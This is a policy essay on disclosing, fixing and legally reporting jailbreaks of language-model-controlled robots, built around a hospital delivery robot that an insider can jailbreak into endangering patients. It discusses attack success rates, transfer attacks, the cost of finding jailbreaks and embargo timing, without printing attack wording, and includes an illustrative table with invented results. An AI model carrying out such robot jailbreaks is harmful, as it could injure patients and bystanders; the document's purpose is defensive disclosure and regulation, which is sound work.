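The theorem is about prompts, of which there are infinitely many. Suppose the integrator lets the model choose among 40 stations and three speeds, and otherwise only wait or open a drawer. The model can then issue only 122 commands (40 × 3 + 2), however a request is worded, and an engineer can test how the controller handles each one. Vassilev's proof doesn't rule this out, although he counts safety interlocks among the guardrails.

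Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, states the difference more exactly. He imagines a gatekeeper that reads an AI assistant's programs and must admit only those that never perform a forbidden operation. If the assistant can write any program, with no limit on running time, then running the programs will eventually expose every violation, but no set of checkable rules can approve all the safe programs and no others. A gatekeeper that accepts only plans of one simple, recognizable form can check them perfectly, but it will reject some safe programs. In experiments on small finite systems, the simplest allowlists of this kind never admitted an unsafe system, but they accepted only 72 per cent of safe systems with three states and 47 per cent of those with five.

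Limiting the delivery robot to a short list of commands leaves three problems open. Commands that are harmless singly can be harmful in sequence, and 122 commands allow about 27 billion sequences of five. Franco and Gershenson prove that checking a bounded agent is possible in principle but intractable in general. A rule that applies to each command regardless of what came before, such as a speed limit, avoids the need to search through sequences.

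They also prove that agents that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For instance, two robots might each have permission to wait in a corridor and together block it. No list of commands can show whether someone is standing on the route to the pharmacy, so the robot still depends on its sensors and brakes.

The approach suits a model that plans by choosing actions from a list. A vision-language-action model outputs a stream of numbers for the motors, so the integrator can only limit the range of those numbers.

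### What a "fixed" entry should contain

An honest entry would let a hospital see what changed, how well it worked and when the result expires. For the delivery robot it might look like this, with invented results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Reduced, not removed |
| Versions tested | Model, filter and controller, plus any model that takes over blocked requests |
| Before the change | 20 successes in 100 trials |
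| Reported wording, after | 0 in 100 (upper limit about 3 per cent) |
| New wordings, after | 3 in 300, or 1 per cent (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 2.9) |
| Normal work | 196 of 200 deliveries completed, compared with 198 before |
| Compensating measure | Limit of 0.5 metres per second on wards, separate from the model |
| Worst remaining outcome | A frail patient could fall and break a hip |
| Not covered | Spoken orders, and older robots without the limiter |
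| Retest | By 1 March 2027, and before any change to the model, filter or controller |

Wordings have two rows so that a successful block doesn't hide a weak repair. The intervals assume independent trials, so the full report should also list results by wording and corridor. Liu and colleagues recommend that testers publish the delay a defence adds, how often it intervenes and how well the robot recovers, along with the safety gain and the effect on normal tasks.

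The entry needs a retest date because a fix can stop working even if nobody changes the robot. Anthropic warns that Fable 5's classifiers "might change over time" in response to feedback, and says in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that it is keen to widen access to the model, partly through classifier improvements. Loosening a filter that blocks too many harmless requests is reasonable, but it could make an old jailbreak work again. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes tying the component that judges safety to a version number and changing it only through a controlled release. An integrator can't control versions this way if the developer updates a hosted model without notice, but a fixed retest date at least limits how long a reopened flaw goes unnoticed.

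Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house to publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks. Those figures will be misleading unless everyone agrees how low a jailbreak's remaining success rate must be for it to count as fixed. Otherwise, a developer that blocks one sentence within an hour will look better than an integrator that spends a month fitting speed limiters.

### When the embargo should end

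An ordinary embargo ends when the vendor releases a patch. Users can then protect themselves, and the details become less useful to attackers as more users install it. A jailbreak's success rate can fall in steps for years without ever reaching a complete fix, so an embargo that waits for one could be permanent.

There is little evidence on how long an embargo should last. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the older norm in software as "a few months". In three of the cases described earlier (CERT/CC's chatbot jailbreaks, OT:ICEFALL and UniPwn), the first companies notified had between 50 and 129 days before publication. Unitree still had no working fix two weeks after publication, and many makers of industrial equipment had not yet issued their own advisories. These cases suggest that a deadline leads to publication but does not guarantee a fix. They do not show how quickly the vendors would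 have acted without a deadline.

The argument for publishing everything, including the wording of the attacks, is that it allows independent testing. Because researchers had published their attacks, outsiders were able to find that RoboGuard performed worse on other robots. *RoboJailBench* took all its attack methods from public sources, and it argues that the resulting prompts "can serve a constructive purpose". A hospital that had the wording could test its own robot instead of having to trust the integrator.

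But those researchers worked in simulation or on research systems. Wording that works on a product in daily use is more dangerous, and it may also work on other products. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that attackers tune on a small open model and then use on a different one. Against GPT-4o without a filter, 53 per cent of those attempts ended in harm, although some of the instructions might have worked without the attack. NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that when hackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, it is "usually a short time" before someone exploits the same weakness elsewhere. So one developer's fix is a poor reason to release the wording while other integrators' robots remain untested.

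Publishing the results without the prompts avoids most of that risk. Buyers, regulators and journalists would still learn which robot failed, how often and what could happen. The looser secrecy agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would allow this for chatbots. Readers couldn't check the finding themselves, so the researcher should give the prompts to an independent tester and to every developer whose model might share the weakness. Withholding the prompts delays attackers only briefly if they can find another that works for $58, FAR.AI's average for Grok 4.5, and longer if the search costs thousands of dollars.

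It makes sense to tell only operators at first because they can act immediately and bystanders can't. Someone who reads about a flaw in their home computer can install an update or unplug the machine, but a patient with a walking frame can't slow the robot down and may not know that it runs on a language model. Early publicity would do little to protect that patient and could alert an attacker. But the patient also has the most to lose if the hospital ignores the warning, and if the notice stayed private permanently, nobody outside the hospital would have a reason to ask about it. Even the notice to operators should leave out the attack's wording, because the attack requires a staff login and operators employ the people most able to carry it out.

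These considerations favour releasing the information in stages. Operators should hear within days what the jailbroken robot can do and how to limit it. The public should get the results and the fix record on a date set at the start, perhaps 90 days after the report, whether or not the rate has fallen. That date should move forward if attacks occur or the information leaks, because Dragos saw attacks continue while it waited more than 90 days for vendors to disclose. A fixed date also gives researchers a reason to cooperate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many who dislike indefinite secrecy agreements already post their jailbreaks on X.

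The wording can stay private for longer, until it no longer works on the models in service or the robots that use them have limits outside the model. Some robots will never meet either condition, because their makers have stopped supporting them or gone out of business. Waiting for those machines would keep the results secret for as long as any hospital used one. It is better to publish the results on schedule, say that no repair is coming, and withhold the wording until the hospitals have taken the robots out of service.

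## When the law requires a report

A researcher and an integrator can agree to keep a jailbreak private for 90 days, but they can't waive a reporting deadline set by law. Which deadlines apply depends largely on whether an attacker has used the jailbreak and whether anyone was hurt. In the delivery robot case, a researcher may only have demonstrated the jailbreak with a dummy, an attacker may have used it in a corridor where everyone got out of the way, or an attacker may have used it and broken a patient's hip.

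The newest reporting duty comes from the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, which covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The EU also has an AI Act, which the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed considerably in July, and a *Machinery Regulation* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. China makes manufacturers report flaws, and the United States makes companies report crashes of automated vehicles. For the delivery robot, the duties look roughly like this:

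| Law | Only demonstrated | Used, nobody hurt | Used, patient injured | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Nothing to the authorities | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72, final report later | The same | Integrator |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Nothing | Usually nothing | Nothing yet for machinery; similar rules due by August 2028 | Integrator |
| AI Act, the largest general-purpose models | Nothing | Usually nothing | Report "without undue delay" | Model developer |
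| Machinery Regulation | Notice to authorities, if the robot breaks the safety rules and is dangerous | The same | The same | Integrator |
| China's vulnerability rules | Report within 48 hours, if a jailbreak counts | The same | The same | Manufacturer in China |
| US crash reporting | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, because the robot is not a road vehicle | Nobody |

### Whether a jailbreak fits the Cyber Resilience Act

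The CRA defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act defines cyber threats broadly enough to include actions that could harm people who don't use the system, such as a patient in the corridor. The CRA's definition has no minimum success rate and no exception for imperfect detection, which is the exception that makes it so uncertain whether a jailbreak can get a CVE number. "Susceptibility" fairly describes a model that can sometimes be jailbroken with the right wording, though an integrator could argue that occasional failures to refuse are normal for language models. The definition doesn't mention jailbreaks, and reporting began only on 11 September 2026, so courts have had little time to settle whether it covers them.

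Manufacturers must report a vulnerability only when it is "actively exploited", which requires reliable evidence that someone with malicious intent has used it against a system whose owner had not agreed to this. The CRA's preamble adds that they should not have to report flaws found in good-faith testing. The researcher's 20 successes in 100 trials therefore create no duty to tell the authorities, however badly the robot could hurt someone.

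An attack that injures no one normally creates a duty to report, but a jailbreak may not always fit the definition of exploitation. If each attempt independently has a 20 per cent chance of success, someone who tries the wording three times and gives up has a 51 per cent chance of achieving nothing (0.8³). It would be a stretch to call a refused command exploitation, so if every attempt fails, the integrator could know that someone is trying to run patients over and still have no duty to report it.

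It is also hard to say whether the attacker had permission, because the attacker in this case has a staff login. The sensible reading is that the hospital lets staff send the robot on errands but not use it to hurt people, though the definition doesn't mention insiders. It is also unclear how to treat two bored porters who jailbreak the robot for fun, since they are not testing its security in good faith but may not be malicious.

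Manufacturers must also report "severe incidents", but the law's text and its preamble differ on what counts as one. Under Article 14, an incident is severe if it could damage a product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions. Steering is an important function of a 150 kg robot, so the porters' prank might qualify. The preamble, however, describes severe incidents as attacks on the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance, such as putting malicious code in an official update. A robot hijacked in a hospital would not qualify under that description.

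*Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the EU's "actively exploited" vulnerabilities with the "known exploited" ones that US authorities track. Unlike CISA's catalogue, the EU definition doesn't require a CVE number, so a jailbreak that the CVE Program rejected could still be reportable in Europe.

### From the early warning to the final report

Suppose a hospital technician finds a successful attack in the robot's log and phones the integrator at 10:00 on 2 February 2027. The integrator must send an early warning by 10:00 on 3 February, listing the EU countries where it knows the robot is on sale. By 10:00 on 5 February it must describe the product, the general nature of the attack and any measures it or its customers can take. The final report covers the flaw's severity and impact, the remedy, and whatever the integrator knows about the attacker. An injury would not shorten any of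 these deadlines.

The reports go through one website to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the site was running by mid-September.

Under the CRA, the final report is due within 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available. If an integrator has a speed limit ready on 12 February, its final report is due by 26 February, even if the jailbreak still works. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) counts the 14 days from when "a corrective measure (e.g. patch) is available", and the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* web page on reporting also mentions only a corrective measure. An integrator that relies on these summaries and expects never to remove the jailbreak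 completely might wrongly conclude that its final report will never fall due.

When the 24 hours begin is less clear. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says a customer complaint or a media report can start the period, and it advises companies to decide in advance what counts as becoming aware and who makes that judgement. The CRA's preamble refers to cases in which the manufacturer "establishes" that a breach has occurred, which suggests that the manufacturer may investigate first. But it needs only evidence of an attack, which may already be in the hospital's log, so an engineer who repeats the wording five times and sees nothing happen has no good reason to hold back the warning.

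The reporting duties extend to products already on the market, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Addleshaw Goddard adds that guidance the Commission published in July confirms the duties continue after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. This guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to follow it. Hospitals could therefore hear about attacks on robots that no longer get updates.

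Operators should hear directly from the integrator, because the CRA requires a manufacturer to tell affected users, and all users where appropriate, about the flaw and what they can do. If the manufacturer is slow, the CSIRT may warn users itself. Such a warning is similar to the early notice a staged release would give operators, but it comes only after an attack.

An agreed embargo does not suspend these reporting requirements. The CSIRT that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. It may delay this for security reasons, including a coordinated disclosure still under way. A Commission regulation, reproduced by Springlex (2026), limits one kind of delay to 72 hours, after which the CSIRT must share the report if no effective mitigation is available. A developer could rarely retrain a model in three days, but an integrator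 might be able to lower a speed setting.

### Which company has to report

The CRA places these duties on the manufacturer, the company that sells the product under its own name. For the delivery robot, that is usually the integrator. A Chinese integrator with no European office has the same duties. It reports in the country of the authorized representative that handles most of its products. If it has no such representative, the country is determined by its importers, then its distributors, then its users.

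A language model that runs on the robot is part of the product, but it is less clear whether one that runs on its developer's servers is. The CRA treats remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed the software or was responsible for its design, and the preamble excludes cloud services that others designed independently. A general-purpose model that the robot contacts over the internet therefore seems not to be part of the product, so its developer may have nothing to report under the CRA. The integrator would still have something to report, because a robot that carries out any command the model sends, with no independent check, has a weakness of its own.

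From 11 December 2027, when most of the remaining CRA rules apply, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will have to tell the component's maker, whether or not anyone has exploited it. If the model counts as a component, the integrator will have to pass the researcher's demonstration on to the model's developer. But the rule doesn't oblige the developer to warn other integrators about a jailbreak that nobody has yet used in an attack.

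The CRA excludes some machines, including medical devices, most road vehicles, certified aircraft and equipment built exclusively for defence. The hospital, as a user, has no duty under the CRA either. But NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security, requires larger hospitals to report significant incidents in their own systems, with the first report also due within 24 hours.

### Injuries under the AI Act

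The duty to report under the AI Act depends much more on what happens to people. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or to serious harm to someone's health, so a broken hip should count. The word "indirectly" also makes it harder for a developer to argue that the robot, rather than the model, hit the patient.

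Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, as Latham & Watkins explains. They normally have up to 15 days, or 10 if someone dies. But the article doesn't apply directly to the delivery robot. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery into a group of products exempt from most of the Act, including Article 73. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 predates this change, so integrators should be careful about relying on it.

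Even then, the delivery robot may not qualify as high-risk. That depends partly on whether its model is a "safety component", which the Omnibus redefined as a component whose purpose is to reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The model's purpose is to deliver medicines, so it doesn't meet the first condition, but its failure can clearly endanger a patient. The preamble suggests a narrower reading, because it says that the change should keep the high-risk category from growing too wide and that automation and convenience are not safety functions. An integrator would cite the preamble against an injured patient's lawyer who relied on the definition. The AI Act also counts the robot as high-risk only if it needs a safety assessment by an outside body, and not every delivery robot does.

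The model's developer may already have a duty to report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes Article 55, under which providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The leading companies' large models probably pass that threshold, while a small vision-language-action model that runs on the robot probably doesn't. Whether a broken hip must be reported could therefore depend on which model controlled the robot.

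A developer can report only an injury it hears about. If the hospital tells the integrator and the integrator tells nobody, the developer will see at most one odd request among millions. Integrators should therefore have to tell the developer about injuries as a condition of using the model.

### Cybersecurity in the Machinery Regulation

EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the regulation is now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The regulation's cybersecurity rules are design requirements. Machines must protect the software and data that safety depends on from corruption, and must keep evidence of interference with that software. Control systems must also withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard.

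A jailbreak does not corrupt anything in the ordinary sense, because it leaves the model's files unchanged. The requirement for control systems fits better. Now that researchers have publicly jailbroken several robots, it is hard to call an attempt on a hospital robot unforeseeable. It is debatable whether a member of the hospital's own staff is a "third party".

These rules matter for reporting because a manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine breaks the regulation must correct the problem and, if the machine endangers people, inform the national authorities immediately. This duty applies even if no one has attacked the machine, so the researcher's demonstration could trigger it by showing that nothing outside the model would stop the robot from hitting someone. An integrator that had fitted a speed limiter would have a good argument that its robot complies.

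This is the EU duty most likely to apply to a jailbreak before anyone has been attacked, although it was not written with jailbreaks in mind. It covers only machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, so it excludes robots already on the wards. It also leaves the integrator to judge whether its own product is dangerous.

### China's 48 hours

China's *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* have applied since September 2021. A company that provides hardware or software in China must report a vulnerability in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The report must cover the affected product and version, the vulnerability's technical features, and the harm it could cause. The duty applies even if no attack has occurred, so it arises much earlier than under the CRA. The provisions don't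 specify whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

Because leading robot makers such as Unitree are Chinese, the rule affects disclosures that begin outside China. The researchers who found the UniPwn flaw first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. If that message counted as Unitree learning of the flaw, the company should have reported it to the ministry by 16 May, about four months before the public learned of it.

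Early reporting lets an authority warn users even if the manufacturer does nothing. But it also gives a government advance knowledge of flaws that it could use for spying or sabotage. The EU's 24-hour rule carries some of the same risk, but it applies to flaws that at least one attacker already knows.

A researcher who reports the delivery robot's jailbreak to a Chinese maker of the wheeled base should assume that the authorities will see the whole report. The maker can add a speed limit without knowing the jailbreak's wording, so the report can describe the dangerous movement and leave the wording out. A Chinese company that developed the model would need the wording to train the model against the jailbreak.

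The provisions also apply to researchers. They restrict publishing a flaw before a fix is available, and they prohibit releasing tools made to exploit flaws or giving unpublished details to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's provider. A researcher in China could therefore tell a foreign integrator about a flaw in the integrator's own robot, but perhaps could not tell a foreign hospital or CERT/CC.

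### Reporting crashes instead of flaws

US rules for automated vehicles require companies to report certain crashes, so companies don't have to decide what counts as a flaw. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system, or one of the more advanced driver-assistance systems, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the June 2025 version of the order, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. They have to report a crash whether it followed a jailbreak or a sensor fault, even if they never find out which it was.

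Concealing a crash is risky because other people usually witness it. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The agency learned of it anyway, and Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A company that leaves a jailbreak out of a report is much less likely to be contradicted, because the only evidence may be in its own logs.

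Crash-reporting rules apply only after somebody has been hit. On the earlier rough figures for an attacker who waits until a person appears, each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of a hijacking and a 2 per cent chance of a collision, so the first hijacking would take five attempts on average and the first collision 50. The CRA would cover the hijacking if anyone noticed it. Crash reports also rarely show what to fix. Regulators would do best to have both kinds of rule, because a hospital that never checks its logs could miss a hijacking but would still notice an injured patient.

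The delivery robot falls outside the US order because it is not a motor vehicle on a public road. The FDA's rules don't apply either, unless the robot is a medical device. A robot vacuum cleaner, by contrast, is a consumer product, so its manufacturer has 24 hours to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard.

### Protection for researchers

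The EU protects reporting better than it protects testing. Under the CRA, a researcher who voluntarily reports a flaw to a CSIRT takes on no new obligations, and the report alone does not increase anyone's liability. But the researcher could still be criminally prosecuted, and the protection doesn't make the 100 trials lawful. According to the preamble, researchers in some countries could face criminal or civil liability. It includes a non-binding recommendation that governments adopt guidelines against prosecution and an exemption from civil claims. Belgium has gone further, and since 2023 has protected researchers who meet certain conditions, including prompt reporting.

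From December 2027, manufacturers that sell in the EU will also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools. Hypershell, the exoskeleton maker, could then no longer refuse reports about products the CRA covers. The law doesn't require manufacturers to promise in the policy that they won't sue.

In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop state prosecutors or private lawsuits, and a later administration can withdraw it. US copyright law also has an exemption for good-faith security research on devices. In 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend a similar exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI models, partly because researchers' main obstacle was the companies' terms of use, which a copyright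 exemption can't override.

Both US protections depend on the work being research into a security flaw. A developer that classes jailbreaks as a content problem, as several do when they exclude them from bounty programmes, could argue that the researcher was not doing security research. The researcher's case is stronger for the delivery robot, since taking control of a machine is close to what these rules were meant to cover, but it would be better to have written permission from the hospital and the integrator before the first trial. That permission should also settle who pays if something goes wrong, because a good-faith policy can keep a researcher from being charged with hacking but is no defence against an injury claim from a visitor who walks into the corridor during a trial.
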